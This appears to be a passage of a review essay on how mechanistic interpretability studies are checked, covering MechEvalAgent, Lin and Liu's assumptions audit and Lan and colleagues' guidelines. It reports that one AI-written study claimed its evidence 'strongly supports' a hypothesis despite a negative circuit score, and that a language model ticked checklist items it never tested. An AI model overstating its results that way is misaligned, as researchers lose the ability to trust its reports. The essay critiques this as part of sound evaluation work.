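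A single working example was enough to pass, and the agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input. Suppose that each attempt tests one random input and that the finding holds on only half of all new inputs. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Bai and colleagues counted a pass only if three separate evaluations all gave one. This lowers the chance that a finding which fails half the time will pass, but only to 67% (0.875³).

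All the failures to generalize were in repositories written by people. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of tasks, since people's repositories often contained code made for one type of model, while the AI agents' tasks weren't tied to one. The difference therefore doesn't mean that research by AI agents generalizes better. They also say a pass doesn't guarantee that a result transfers to other models. In some cases the agent had checked only a general point, such as whether the early layers of a new model play a similar role, and the human reviewers thought this wasn't enough.

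MechEvalAgent was more informative about problems inside a study. Over 90% of the outputs had at least one failure in reproducibility, often because code didn't run, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that the results don't support. In one AI-written study, the circuit proposed for the Mary-and-John sentences kept −4.2% of the model's score, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The report still concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. A reviewer could catch this by comparing that wording with the score, without running any code.

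Other problems are hard to judge from the text. The full version of MechEvalAgent matched the human reviewers on more than 80% of the checklist items. Versions that couldn't run the code matched them on only about 45%, partly because they gave too many studies failing marks. The comparison used one human reviewer per study, and all three reviewers co-wrote the paper.

The human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per output on average, and 3.35 hours for the repositories written by people. Few volunteer reviewers have that much time to run code. Testing one template would take less time if authors supplied a function that takes a list of prompts and returns the model's and the circuit's scores.

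### Unstated assumptions

A causal claim also depends on assumptions that a scope statement may not include. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to list these assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each and what would count against it. One such assumption is that ablating one part of a model doesn't bring another part into use, which a high faithfulness score doesn't show.

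The researchers examined ten papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no such section. The second result adds little, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and so could not have seen a section in the main text. The evidence for missing sections comes mainly from the first ten papers, which the researchers chose deliberately and one person coded. In the larger audit, the two coders often disagreed about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, and their agreement was 0.26 after correcting for chance.

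Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions are also wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26, and that the paper "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways. But the paper explains its completeness test with a toy model that has two parallel circuits, either of which can do the task. Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main heads that copy the name, found that the logit difference fell by only 5%, and identified the backup heads that took over. They also reported that their circuit failed the strictest version of the completeness test. It is hard to see why the audit codes this paper as having no falsifiability test.

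Lin and Liu are right that the paper doesn't list its assumptions in one place. The statement for the 26-head circuit could include another entry:

- **Assumption:** Replacing a head's activation doesn't bring other heads into use. This is false for the three main heads that copy the name, because backup heads take over.

### Guidelines and checklists

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers develop shared guidelines for checking this kind of work. It also proposes an online platform where people can post replications, negative results and criticism, and use them to revise the guidelines. Much of this information is now hard to find. For example, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered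 only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher, who was unsure how to interpret this result, reported it in a comment under a forum post, so someone who checked only the circuit's paper would have missed it.

Their example guideline for activation patching has ten steps. Several, such as examining the prompts and repeating the experiment with other prompt distributions, overlap with the four checks above. Others go beyond those checks, such as checking whether the metric fits the hypothesis, which a reviewer who looks only at inputs could easily forget.

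Lan and colleagues illustrate the steps with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes the first seven checks. The auditors then notice that it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". Several components that had seemed important have almost no effect, or a negative one, when measured by logit difference. The guideline recommends logit difference over raw probability, but logit difference can also miss the effect of an ablation, so a reviewer would do better to ask for both.

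The same researchers warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". They want people to treat guidelines as minimum requirements that can be revised, not as a final test of quality.

Their own demonstration shows how the problem could arise. They gave a language model a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit and asked whether the text contained evidence on ten points. The model, which read the text but ran no experiments, ticked eight, including robustness on held-out or shifted data. The two failures concerned random seeds and ties between components. The robustness item also doesn't distinguish new names in an old template from a new template, so a circuit could get that tick without being tested on a new template.
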